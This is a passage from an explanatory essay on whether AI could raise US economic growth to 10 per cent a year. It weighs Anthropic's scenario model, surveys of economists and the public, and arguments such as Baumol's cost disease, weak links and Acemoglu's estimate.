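The published chart of this path labels only its end point, so the earlier GDP figures are estimates. The 2029 figure follows from the published results. Growth in the final year exceeds growth without AI by 13.4 points, so the gap between GDP with and without AI must have been about 16 per cent a year earlier. The figures for 2027 and 2028 assume a similar relation between the work AI does and the size of the gap. On these estimates, yearly growth passes 10 per cent near the end of 2028.

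Growth depends on how much more work AI does than it did a year before. In this model, AI's share of paid work rises from 7.5 to 17 per cent during 2028. Growth of 10 per cent therefore requires AI to take over about a tenth of all paid work in a single year, do nine-tenths of that work without a worker, and produce about twice as much for the same cost.

Growth during 2027 would be only a little over 3 per cent in the substantial scenario, against about 6 per cent in the extreme one. That difference should be visible in the national accounts by early 2028 unless something else disturbs the economy. Korinek told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how rapidly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains were growing. These inputs may be easier to read than GDP at first, since the scenarios differ little in output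 before the end of 2027.

### What the public's expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents judged when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also predicted how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

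The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 but expects people to use it for only 40 per cent of the work it could do. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3 per cent. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 10 per cent, so about a quarter of respondents gave answers that imply growth of 10 per cent or more.

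That does not mean a quarter of Americans expect such growth, because they were not asked to forecast GDP, and the growth results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The answers about AI's ability also depend heavily on the wording. When asked about their own jobs, cognitive workers typically expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27 per cent of their hours, whereas answers about the list of eight tasks implied 71 per cent. Using the lower figure for all cognitive work would put *m* at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI will be able to do, or they may know about parts of it that a list of tasks leaves out.

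### How much depends on adoption

In the extreme scenario, the share of suitable work that people or firms do with AI rises from 10 to 60 per cent in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues note that people have taken up language models very quickly, but that earlier technologies spread much more slowly through the economy.

Slower adoption would be enough to prevent 10 per cent growth, however capable the systems were. If *d* reached only 0.2, as in the modest scenario, and every other input kept its extreme value, the model's equations would give growth of about 6 per cent in 2029. That is only slightly faster than in the substantial scenario, even though AI would be able to do most cognitive work at more than twice the productivity.

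Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* that the technology would get "really, really good" but enter the economy more slowly. Yet at the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings in Bangkok, he cited the extreme scenario's US GDP of $44 trillion in 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. He said this depended on AI spreading through the economy in the coming year, and he conceded that the number sounded far-fetched. He also argued that it would follow from the technology continuing to improve, but in the model, improvement alone does not produce that figure.

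### Where the capital would come from

The extreme scenario also needs enormous investment. Korinek and colleagues assume, without modelling saving, that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in what capital earns, compared with the path without AI. They acknowledge that saving at historical rates would not supply this much capital in five years, but argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance from world markets and build in a year or two.

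Without AI, capital is worth about 3.5 times annual output, so on their figures the US capital stock would have to grow from roughly $109 trillion at the start of 2026 to $182 trillion four years later. Including replacement of the 5 per cent that wears out each year, investment would equal about 70 per cent of US output over those four years, compared with about a quarter without AI. Foreign lenders could cover part of the difference, but other rich countries would presumably be trying to build data centres too.

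This may be the least plausible part of the scenario, although the calculation is rough. The model has only one kind of capital, so it does not distinguish chips, whose prices fall quickly, from buildings. If capital responds only a third as strongly, GDP in 2030 is 21 per cent above the path without AI, instead of 32 per cent. Growth in the final year would still be roughly 11 per cent if the gap built up in the same pattern. But the average wage would be 9 per cent lower than without AI, and investment would still take about half of output.

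The capital assumption is based on research by Moll, who also commented on the draft. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively.

### Spending, robots and research

Some of the model's omissions make fast growth look easier than it would be. Unemployment of nearly 12 per cent would normally reduce spending, which would lead firms to lay off more workers. The model leaves out this effect, along with financial crises and political resistance to data centres or to AI itself. But it also omits the extra demand from building data centres, which would raise growth for a while.

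The scenarios also leave out robots, so AI cannot take over physical work, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If the extreme scenario's curves continued, AI's share of paid work would grow by 9 percentage points in 2031, down from 13 in 2029, because little cognitive work would be left to automate. Automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, so the boost to growth would eventually fade. Capable robots could prolong the boost, or bring it forward if they arrived before 2030.

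Faster research adds only about 0.2 percentage points to TFP growth in 2030 in the extreme scenario, because the stock of ideas is by then just 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. The effect is small because, in the model, AI raises research budgets only by the same percentage as it raises GDP, physical work still limits what researchers can do, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model also excludes the feedback loops that produce explosive growth in other work by Korinek and his colleagues, so they regard their estimate as probably a lower bound. More than one reviewer thought it was too low.

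But AI research matters more to the scenario than its direct contribution of 0.2 points. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, enters the model through the assumed rise in the gain per task. Anthropic acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require both recursive self-improvement and rapid adoption. The model calculates what would happen to GDP if AI improved that quickly, but it assumes the speed of improvement.

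## What could keep growth well below 10 per cent?

The main economic argument against 10 per cent growth is based on Baumol's cost disease, a pattern that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When manufacturers find ways to make televisions with less labour, televisions get cheaper and households spend a smaller share of their budgets on them. A nursery still needs about as many carers per child as before, and it must pay them enough to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so childcare gets more expensive. Industries with slow productivity growth therefore take up a growing share of spending and pull average growth down.

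People can still be employed to do work that machines are able to do. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond points out that baristas in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips, compared with average pay of $2 to $3 in India, although machines can already pour coffee. Customers with high incomes were willing to pay a person to do it.

### Weak links

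Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to tasks. A weak link is a task that limits output because doing more of other tasks cannot make up for it. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986 although the rest of the craft worked. Economies are less fragile, but whenever the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, even an unlimited supply of some tasks raises output by only a finite amount.

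Computers are the best historical evidence for this. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. US growth nevertheless stayed at about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income going to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing got cheaper faster than its use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one.

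A worked example shows how large the gain from AI could be. Suppose that AI makes tasks accounting for 30 per cent of all costs free, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Let *x* be the supply of those tasks and *y* the supply of all the others, both starting at 1. Then

output = 1 ÷ (0.3/*x* + 0.7/*y*)

When *x* becomes unlimited, 0.3/*x* falls to zero and output rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times its old level. If the freed workers and equipment then move to the remaining tasks, *y* also rises to 1/0.7, and output reaches 1/0.7², or 2.04 times its old level. This is a ceiling because it assumes everyone who moves is as productive in the new work as the people already doing it. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the ceiling is 1.66 times the old level.

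| Time the change takes | Added growth per year if freed workers move | Added growth per year if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| 20 years | 3.6% | 1.8% |

An economy that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year would reach 10 per cent growth only if the technology's whole one-off gain in output arrived within about nine years. If the gain took 20 years, growth would be less than 6 per cent a year, which would still be remarkable for a rich country but would not meet Nadella's benchmark.

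### How long weak links could delay fast growth

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly automation has happened so far. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have missed out on at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. A weakness is that they asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks machines performed at each date. If automation actually happened half as fast as estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

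They then project growth in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and whether some tasks will always need people makes no visible difference for most of this century. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. The faster projection starts from growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual US rate in 2025, so its dates are probably too early. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites 13 per cent for 2040 from a different draft of the paper. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

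Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. So even in the work of the economists who stress them most, weak links don't rule out growth of 10 per cent.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the innovation economist Matt Clancy argued from the same history. If research gets 1 per cent harder each year, while machines take over 1 per cent of research tasks and the people who did them move to the rest, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, and that AI will change the outcome only if it automates tasks much faster or automates all of them. Besiroglu expects automation to be much faster, because earlier machines took over small parts of production and required costly changes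 around them, whereas AI that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once.

Hammond expects growth to speed up and then slow down. He favours a model by the economist Thomas Philippon in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage. A major technology such as electricity makes the yearly amount larger, but the growth rate then declines as the economy gets bigger. Hammond says the speed-up could be "quite dramatic", though he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent.

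### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known estimate of a small effect does not depend on weak links. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. In an article for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu puts it as

gain in TFP = share of tasks automated × average cost saving

If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 20 per cent, and those tasks account for 10 per cent of all costs, it frees resources worth 2 per cent of all costs to produce something else.

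Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks. Based on research on computer vision, he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of these within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Two studies of writers and customer-service staff using AI assistants implied average savings of 27 per cent of labour costs, or 14.4 per cent of total costs. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

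These inputs describe AI as it was in about 2023, and later evidence affects each one differently:

- **Tasks AI can affect.** Korinek and colleagues' starting value of 14 per cent reflects what people already do with Claude. AI's abilities have grown since 2023, and most US workers have cognitive jobs, so 20 per cent looks low for a whole decade.
- **Tasks for which people use it.** The 1.4 per cent of paid work that AI was doing in mid-2026, on the same researchers' rough figures, is already almost a third of what Acemoglu allowed for ten years.
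- **Saving per task.** This input has the least new evidence behind it. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario assumes a gain equivalent to a 26 per cent saving, almost the same as Acemoglu's 27 per cent, while their extreme scenario implies 55 per cent. AI that does a task alone should save more than AI that helps a worker, which is what the earlier studies measured.

If firms used AI for the entire 20 per cent of tasks and saved twice as much on each, TFP would rise by 5.8 per cent over the decade, or about 0.6 points a year. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Neither increase would bring growth near 10 per cent, which would require AI to affect a much larger share of tasks.

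Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. In the worked example, it would give a gain of 30 per cent instead of 104 per cent, because it leaves out the benefit of moving resources as costs fall. This error is negligible with Acemoglu's inputs, but the omission of research is more important. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that AI could double productivity growth just by letting more scientific fields use computation-heavy methods. But doubling US TFP growth would add only about one percentage point to economic growth.

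### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine arguments that growth would stay below 30 per cent a year even with AI that can replace most human labour, and judged how likely each was to be right.

| Objection | Likely to prevent it? | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | The gains would make worldwide restrictions hard to maintain |
| Scarce inputs, such as land and energy | Unlikely | Their use could grow many times over |
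| Slow automation | Unlikely | The last tasks are worth the most, so growth would come late but fast |
| AI that does not reliably do what people want | Unlikely | People would have to keep some tasks, but probably too few |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers would raise output even without new ideas |
| Growth missing from the statistics | Unlikely | Statistical agencies would probably correct large errors |
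| Preference for human service | Very unlikely | It probably covers only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None could replace labour in general |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | People use under a thousandth of the solar energy reaching Earth |

These judgements cover the whole period to 2100, so a delay of 20 years would hardly affect them, but it would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2030.

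### Physical work

Most tasks require physical action, as Clancy pointed out, and capable robots are not guaranteed. Even with a good robot body, an AI might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because only doing the work would produce the data it needs. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the difficulty of robotics one of the more compelling reasons to expect slow automation.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI performed half of all labour, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. However, this assumes that the freed workers stay idle. If all the freed resources moved to the remaining work, the gain could be as much as 78 per cent, which over ten years would add 6 percentage points a year to growth. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would add 8 points. Automating office work alone could therefore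 produce 10 per cent growth for a decade, but only under favourable assumptions about substitution and retraining.

Besiroglu replies that cheap knowledge work would make physical work relatively more valuable, so investors would direct money and AI research towards robots. Clancy answers that for more than a century, rising wages have given firms the same incentive to automate, but this has not made growth accelerate.

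Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect physical capital to remain the bottleneck even after AI can perform every essential task. The computers and robots that AI runs on would then be the slowest-growing input. Because factories can build both, this would limit growth less than a shortage of people would, but growth would still depend on how quickly factories could expand.

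### Energy, chips and land

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and that towns and cities occupy only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. In the debate, Besiroglu said that anyone who thinks a resource will stop growth must show that the economy depends on it, that better technology won't provide a substitute, and that a determined effort couldn't increase its supply about tenfold.

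Those arguments are persuasive about the long run, but growth by 2030 depends on how fast companies can build power stations and chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that an economy can expand quickly, since it sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15 per cent. Hammond objects that China started from a much lower base. He compares such rapid growth in a richer economy to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which a passenger would not survive.

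An unforeseen limit could also hold growth down. World growth has risen roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and in that time one major new limit appeared, the slowing of population growth. From this single case, Erdil and Besiroglu derive a 40 per cent chance that another limit would appear before growth rose another tenfold. The same crude rule gives about 32 per cent for a fivefold rise, from 2 to 10 per cent. They put the chance that such a limit would prevent explosive growth well below 40 per cent, because existing measurements of returns to scale suggest that growth would accelerate, and because a fast-growing AI workforce could produce explosive growth for some time even if a limit did appear.

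### Experiments that take time

Clancy argues that much research alternates between planning and waiting for results, so AI would speed up only part of it. Faster thinking does not make a disease progress or a crop grow faster. Besiroglu suggests reducing the delays by running many experiments at once, designing them better and replacing some with simulations. For example, a company could launch dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. Clancy considers these hopes speculative.

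Some economic models support Besiroglu. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the research, describes one in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Slow experiments are a weaker objection to 10 per cent growth than to explosive growth, because they would hold back new drugs and materials but AI could still take over existing jobs with existing knowledge.

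### Regulation and liability

Clancy lists existing rules that would slow AI down. Drug companies need clinical trials, builders need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers, engineers and plumbers need licences. He expects governments to update these rules eventually, through slow democratic politics. Models of AI and growth often leave such rules out. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, includes weak links and inputs that investment cannot increase, but not laws that reserve jobs such as judge or lawyer for people.

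Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the money at stake would weaken any restriction. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated both bans. Besiroglu adds that the cost of training a given AI model was falling by about 60 per cent a year, which would reduce it to a ten-thousandth of its starting level within a decade. Enforcing limits on training would therefore require ever wider surveillance.

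The British example is about keeping a technology from other countries. A domestic rule, such as one that only a licensed person may sign a prescription, is much easier to enforce. Liability for mistakes can have the same effect without any ban, because firms will keep a person in charge of decisions that could lead to a lawsuit.

Such rules would have to cover a lot of work to hold growth down for long. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were one third, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula still gives an eightfold rise in output. That would add 11 per cent a year to growth if it were spread over 20 years, or about 5 per cent over 40 years. Hammond objects that institutions could not survive such rapid change. He argues that anyone who predicts growth will break through regulation is in effect predicting widespread violations of property rights and a different political system.

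### Reorganising firms

Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and to the investment and reorganisation that firms need before they gain from a new technology. Productivity often falls at first, because managers and staff spend time on changes whose benefits come later.

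*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, based on the effort of handing work between people and AI. Suppose a job has ten steps and AI can do five. If AI does the first five, the work changes hands once, but if AI and human steps alternate, it changes hands nine times, and someone may have to explain or check the work each time. AI can therefore help much more in one job than in another where it can do the same share of the steps. The gains should increase as AI becomes reliable enough to complete longer runs of steps.

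Besiroglu replies that AI able to do everything a worker does would need few changes to existing processes, because an employer could give it a whole job. That is plausible for such AI, but Acemoglu's calculation and most forecasts for the next few years involve AI that does only some of a job's tasks.

### Weak demand

Producing more goods adds to GDP only if someone buys them, and wages now pay for much of what people consume. Growiec and colleagues expect AI to sharply reduce labour's share of income, and most capital income to go to a small group. They cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for company shares, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything).

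Owners could invest their income instead of consuming it, and new robots and data centres count towards GDP. Hammond doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because if owners spent everything on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. But he regards a general shortage of demand as a short-run problem that governments and central banks can correct. To reduce inequality, Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital to pay everyone an income, or giving everyone a share of the capital. Either policy would also support spending.

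People may also tire of having more of the same things. Hammond imagines a pizzeria that becomes ever more productive until its customers want hamburgers instead, and expertise in pizza may not help much in making them. A lasting preference for human teachers, therapists or musicians would have a similar effect. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if people insisted on human labour for a tenth of tasks, output could still rise more than a thousandfold with an elasticity of about 0.7. Their result assumes almost unlimited AI input for all other tasks, so it is of little use for forecasting the next decade.

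### How the obstacles combine

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", rather than any single obstacle, to prevent explosive growth. Materials might be scarce in one industry, data in another and permits in a third. Industries without bottlenecks might progress explosively, but their products would become cheap and soon make up little of GDP.

Several individually unlikely obstacles can add up to a substantial risk. If five obstacles each had an independent 10 per cent chance of preventing fast growth, the chance of at least one doing so would be 41 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true figure is lower than this calculation implies because the obstacles are related. If AI is very good at solving problems, it will help people get round many of the obstacles at once. Clancy makes the converse point that if AI is weaker than expected, the replies to objections about regulation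 and experiments will fail together.

Clancy and Besiroglu debated the chance of explosive growth, which they defined as growth at ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 per cent a year, for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu began at 65 per cent and ended by calling anything from 25 to 75 per cent reasonable. Clancy thought some acceleration very likely, which leaves a wide range of possible growth rates between today's 2 per cent and 20 per cent.

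## What growth do economists and forecasters expect?

The typical academic economist expects US growth to stay close to its recent rate, and to rise by only about one to one and a half percentage points if AI becomes far more capable. The most detailed evidence is a survey of academic economists that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median respondent expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year up to 2030, or by 3.3 per cent if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work by then.

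### Who answered, and what the researchers asked

The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The growth results combine the company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts", so there is no separate growth forecast from the AI industry.

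Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, less published and more often European than those invited, and only two belonged to the "well-known" group that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented economists to correct for differences in experience and location. Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

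Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress.** No freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service worker can outperform AI. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

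An ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a professional and cost no more than the professional's pay. The descriptions covered only what AI could do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or slow integration could delay its use.

Each respondent estimated the probability that experts at the end of 2030 would choose each description as the best match. They then forecast growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave a low value that growth had a 10 per cent chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. This design separates respondents' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about its economic effects.

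### The forecasts

| Median forecast of yearly US growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
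| High value for 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 7.0% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Economists and AI experts together give a median forecast of 4.0 per cent growth for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. The economists' own median is 3.5 per cent with weighting and 4.0 per cent without it. Either rate would be close to the 4.06 per cent average of 1951 to 1973, and no group's median comes near the tenfold acceleration that Davidson discussed.

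Assuming rapid progress, about a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10 per cent or more in the late 2040s. Three-quarters of the economists expect 4.5 per cent or less, but about a quarter of them give growth of 10 per cent at least a one in ten chance. Some respondents expect far faster growth. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who says in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that he took part as a superforecaster, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

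Respondents are also less certain when they assume rapid progress. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts for 2025–2029 into a single distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.5 percentage points overall and 2.0 if progress is rapid.

### Other forecasts on the same scale

The survey's overall median is slightly higher than most official and commercial forecasts. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine others for 2025–2029, including those of the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Congressional Budget Office and Goldman Sachs. Eight lie between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. The ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, is 2.8 per cent. The two forecasts that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 per cent.

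Studies of AI usually estimate how much it will add to the economy. Some give the total increase in output, which sounds larger than the same gain stated as a yearly rate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic model at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make US GDP 1.5 per cent larger by 2035 and 3.7 per cent larger by 2075. That adds 0.15 percentage points a year to growth over the first decade and about 0.07 over the half-century. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

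| Forecast | Period | Yearly US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight official and commercial forecasts | 2025–2029 | 1.9–2.1% |
| Penn Wharton's AI effect, added to 2% | 2025–2035 | about 2.15% |
| OECD's AI effect, added to 2% | Ten years | 2.4–3.3% |
| Economists in the survey, overall | 2025–2029 | 2.5% |
| Office of Management and Budget | 2025–2029 | 2.8% |
| Economists in the survey, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 3.5% |
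| AI experts in the survey, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 5.3% |
| Jack Clark's $44 trillion economy | 2026–2029 | about 9% |

The two additions assume that growth without AI would be 2 per cent and that higher productivity raises GDP by the same percentage. The last row converts the conditional figure that Clark took from Anthropic's extreme scenario. US output was roughly $31 trillion at the start of 2026, so it would have to grow about 9 per cent a year to reach $44 trillion in four years, if both figures are in the same prices.

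In a 2025 interview that Karger and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The median economist in their survey expects 6 per cent unemployment in 2030 even if AI progress is rapid. AI executives and economists therefore disagree about jobs as well as output, even when the economists assume very capable AI.

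### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters mostly agree about the effects capable AI would have on the economy, including how fast it would spread, but disagree about whether it will arrive. The models give this some support, since Acemoglu's small estimate and the explosive growth that Trammell and Korinek describe partly reflect very different assumptions about the AI itself.

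Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the forecasts into four parts. They compare two possibilities, rapid progress and anything slower.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
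| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from the uncertainty that individual forecasters state. Where forecasters disagree with each other, it is almost entirely about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. In economists' forecasts to 2029, disagreement about growth within a scenario has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for disagreement about which scenario will happen.

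The second number is small because economists expect rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point compared with the slower scenarios. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 per cent or more. Moving from 6.7 to 20 per cent would raise someone's growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. People can disagree strongly about AI and still make similar growth forecasts, provided they think AI matters little for growth.

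The result could easily be different in another group. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 8 and 6 per cent if progress is rapid and around 2 per cent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for 3 per cent. If the real economists had all expected 10 per cent growth after rapid progress, the spread in their probabilities would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, slightly more than their actual disagreement about economic effects.

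Cunningham's claim may therefore be accurate for people who believe that very capable AI would transform the economy, but it is wrong about the economists in this survey, who mostly reject that belief. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out people in the AI industry with the most extreme views about progress.

A second survey supports their interpretation. In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers surveys every month. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5 per cent in both. The panels had different members, so the comparison is loose, but the matching forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that beliefs about AI drive them.

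One weakness of the method is that respondents can interpret the same scenario differently. Two people might both assume rapid progress, but one might imagine AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that far exceeds it. The calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Respondents' written explanations suggest that the most common departure from the scenarios was to assume faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which would greatly affect growth. The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so disagreement about which of the two will occur counts as economic too. This second problem looks minor. Economists expect moderate progress to produce only 0.6 percentage points more growth than slow progress, so by a rough estimate the problem accounts for about one of the 16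 percentage points.

### Why expect so little growth from such capable AI?

The economists' most common explanation was slow adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect measured productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Some thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing unrest or a catastrophe. These objections are reasonable for 2030, but slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the late 2040s, when AI with the abilities in the rapid scenario would have been available for at least 15 years.

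Superforecasters relied on historical trends more than anything else, and respondents saw a graph of past growth on the page where they entered their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept the forecasts too close to history. Past growth is usually a good starting point, since frontier economies have grown at about 2 per cent a year through many new technologies. It is less reliable in a scenario where AI can replace most workers, because no earlier technology could do that.

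The wording of the rapid scenario is also compatible with modest growth. AI that costs exactly as much as a professional saves an employer nothing on existing work. It would still matter because companies could produce more of this AI, which is the mechanism behind the theory of buildable labour. But a respondent who imagined AI costing about as much as a human worker, and restricted by regulation, could reasonably expect a small effect on growth.

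The periods chosen for the growth forecasts can hide a burst of fast growth. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, and 2025 was almost over when the survey began. Since the economy grew by 2.1 per cent in 2025, an average of 3.3 per cent requires growth of about 3.6 per cent in the other four years. Averaging also hides a late acceleration. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15 per cent in 2029, average growth for 2025 to 2029 would be only about 7.5 per cent. The second forecast begins in 2045, so neither forecast would capture a burst of growth in the 2030s that faded once most work had been automated. When Karger and colleagues project the size of the economy, they fill the gap with a straight line between the two forecasts, which assumes that no such burst occurs.

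It is doubtful that all respondents worked through what their answers implied. If capital grows as fast as output, growth accounting implies that

growth in output per worker ≈ TFP growth ÷ labour share

With today's TFP growth of 0.97 per cent and labour share of 55.5 per cent, the formula gives growth of 1.7 per cent, close to the actual 1.9. For the late 2040s after rapid progress, the median economist expects TFP growth of 2.5 per cent and a labour share of 45 per cent, which imply growth of 5.6 per cent in output per worker. But the median forecast for labour productivity growth, which should be about the same, is 4.0 per cent. The forecasts would be consistent if investment lagged well behind output, although that would be surprising during a boom in data centres and robots. Medians from separate questions do not have to be consistent, so the gap is only a sign that respondents may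 have underestimated growth given their own assumptions.

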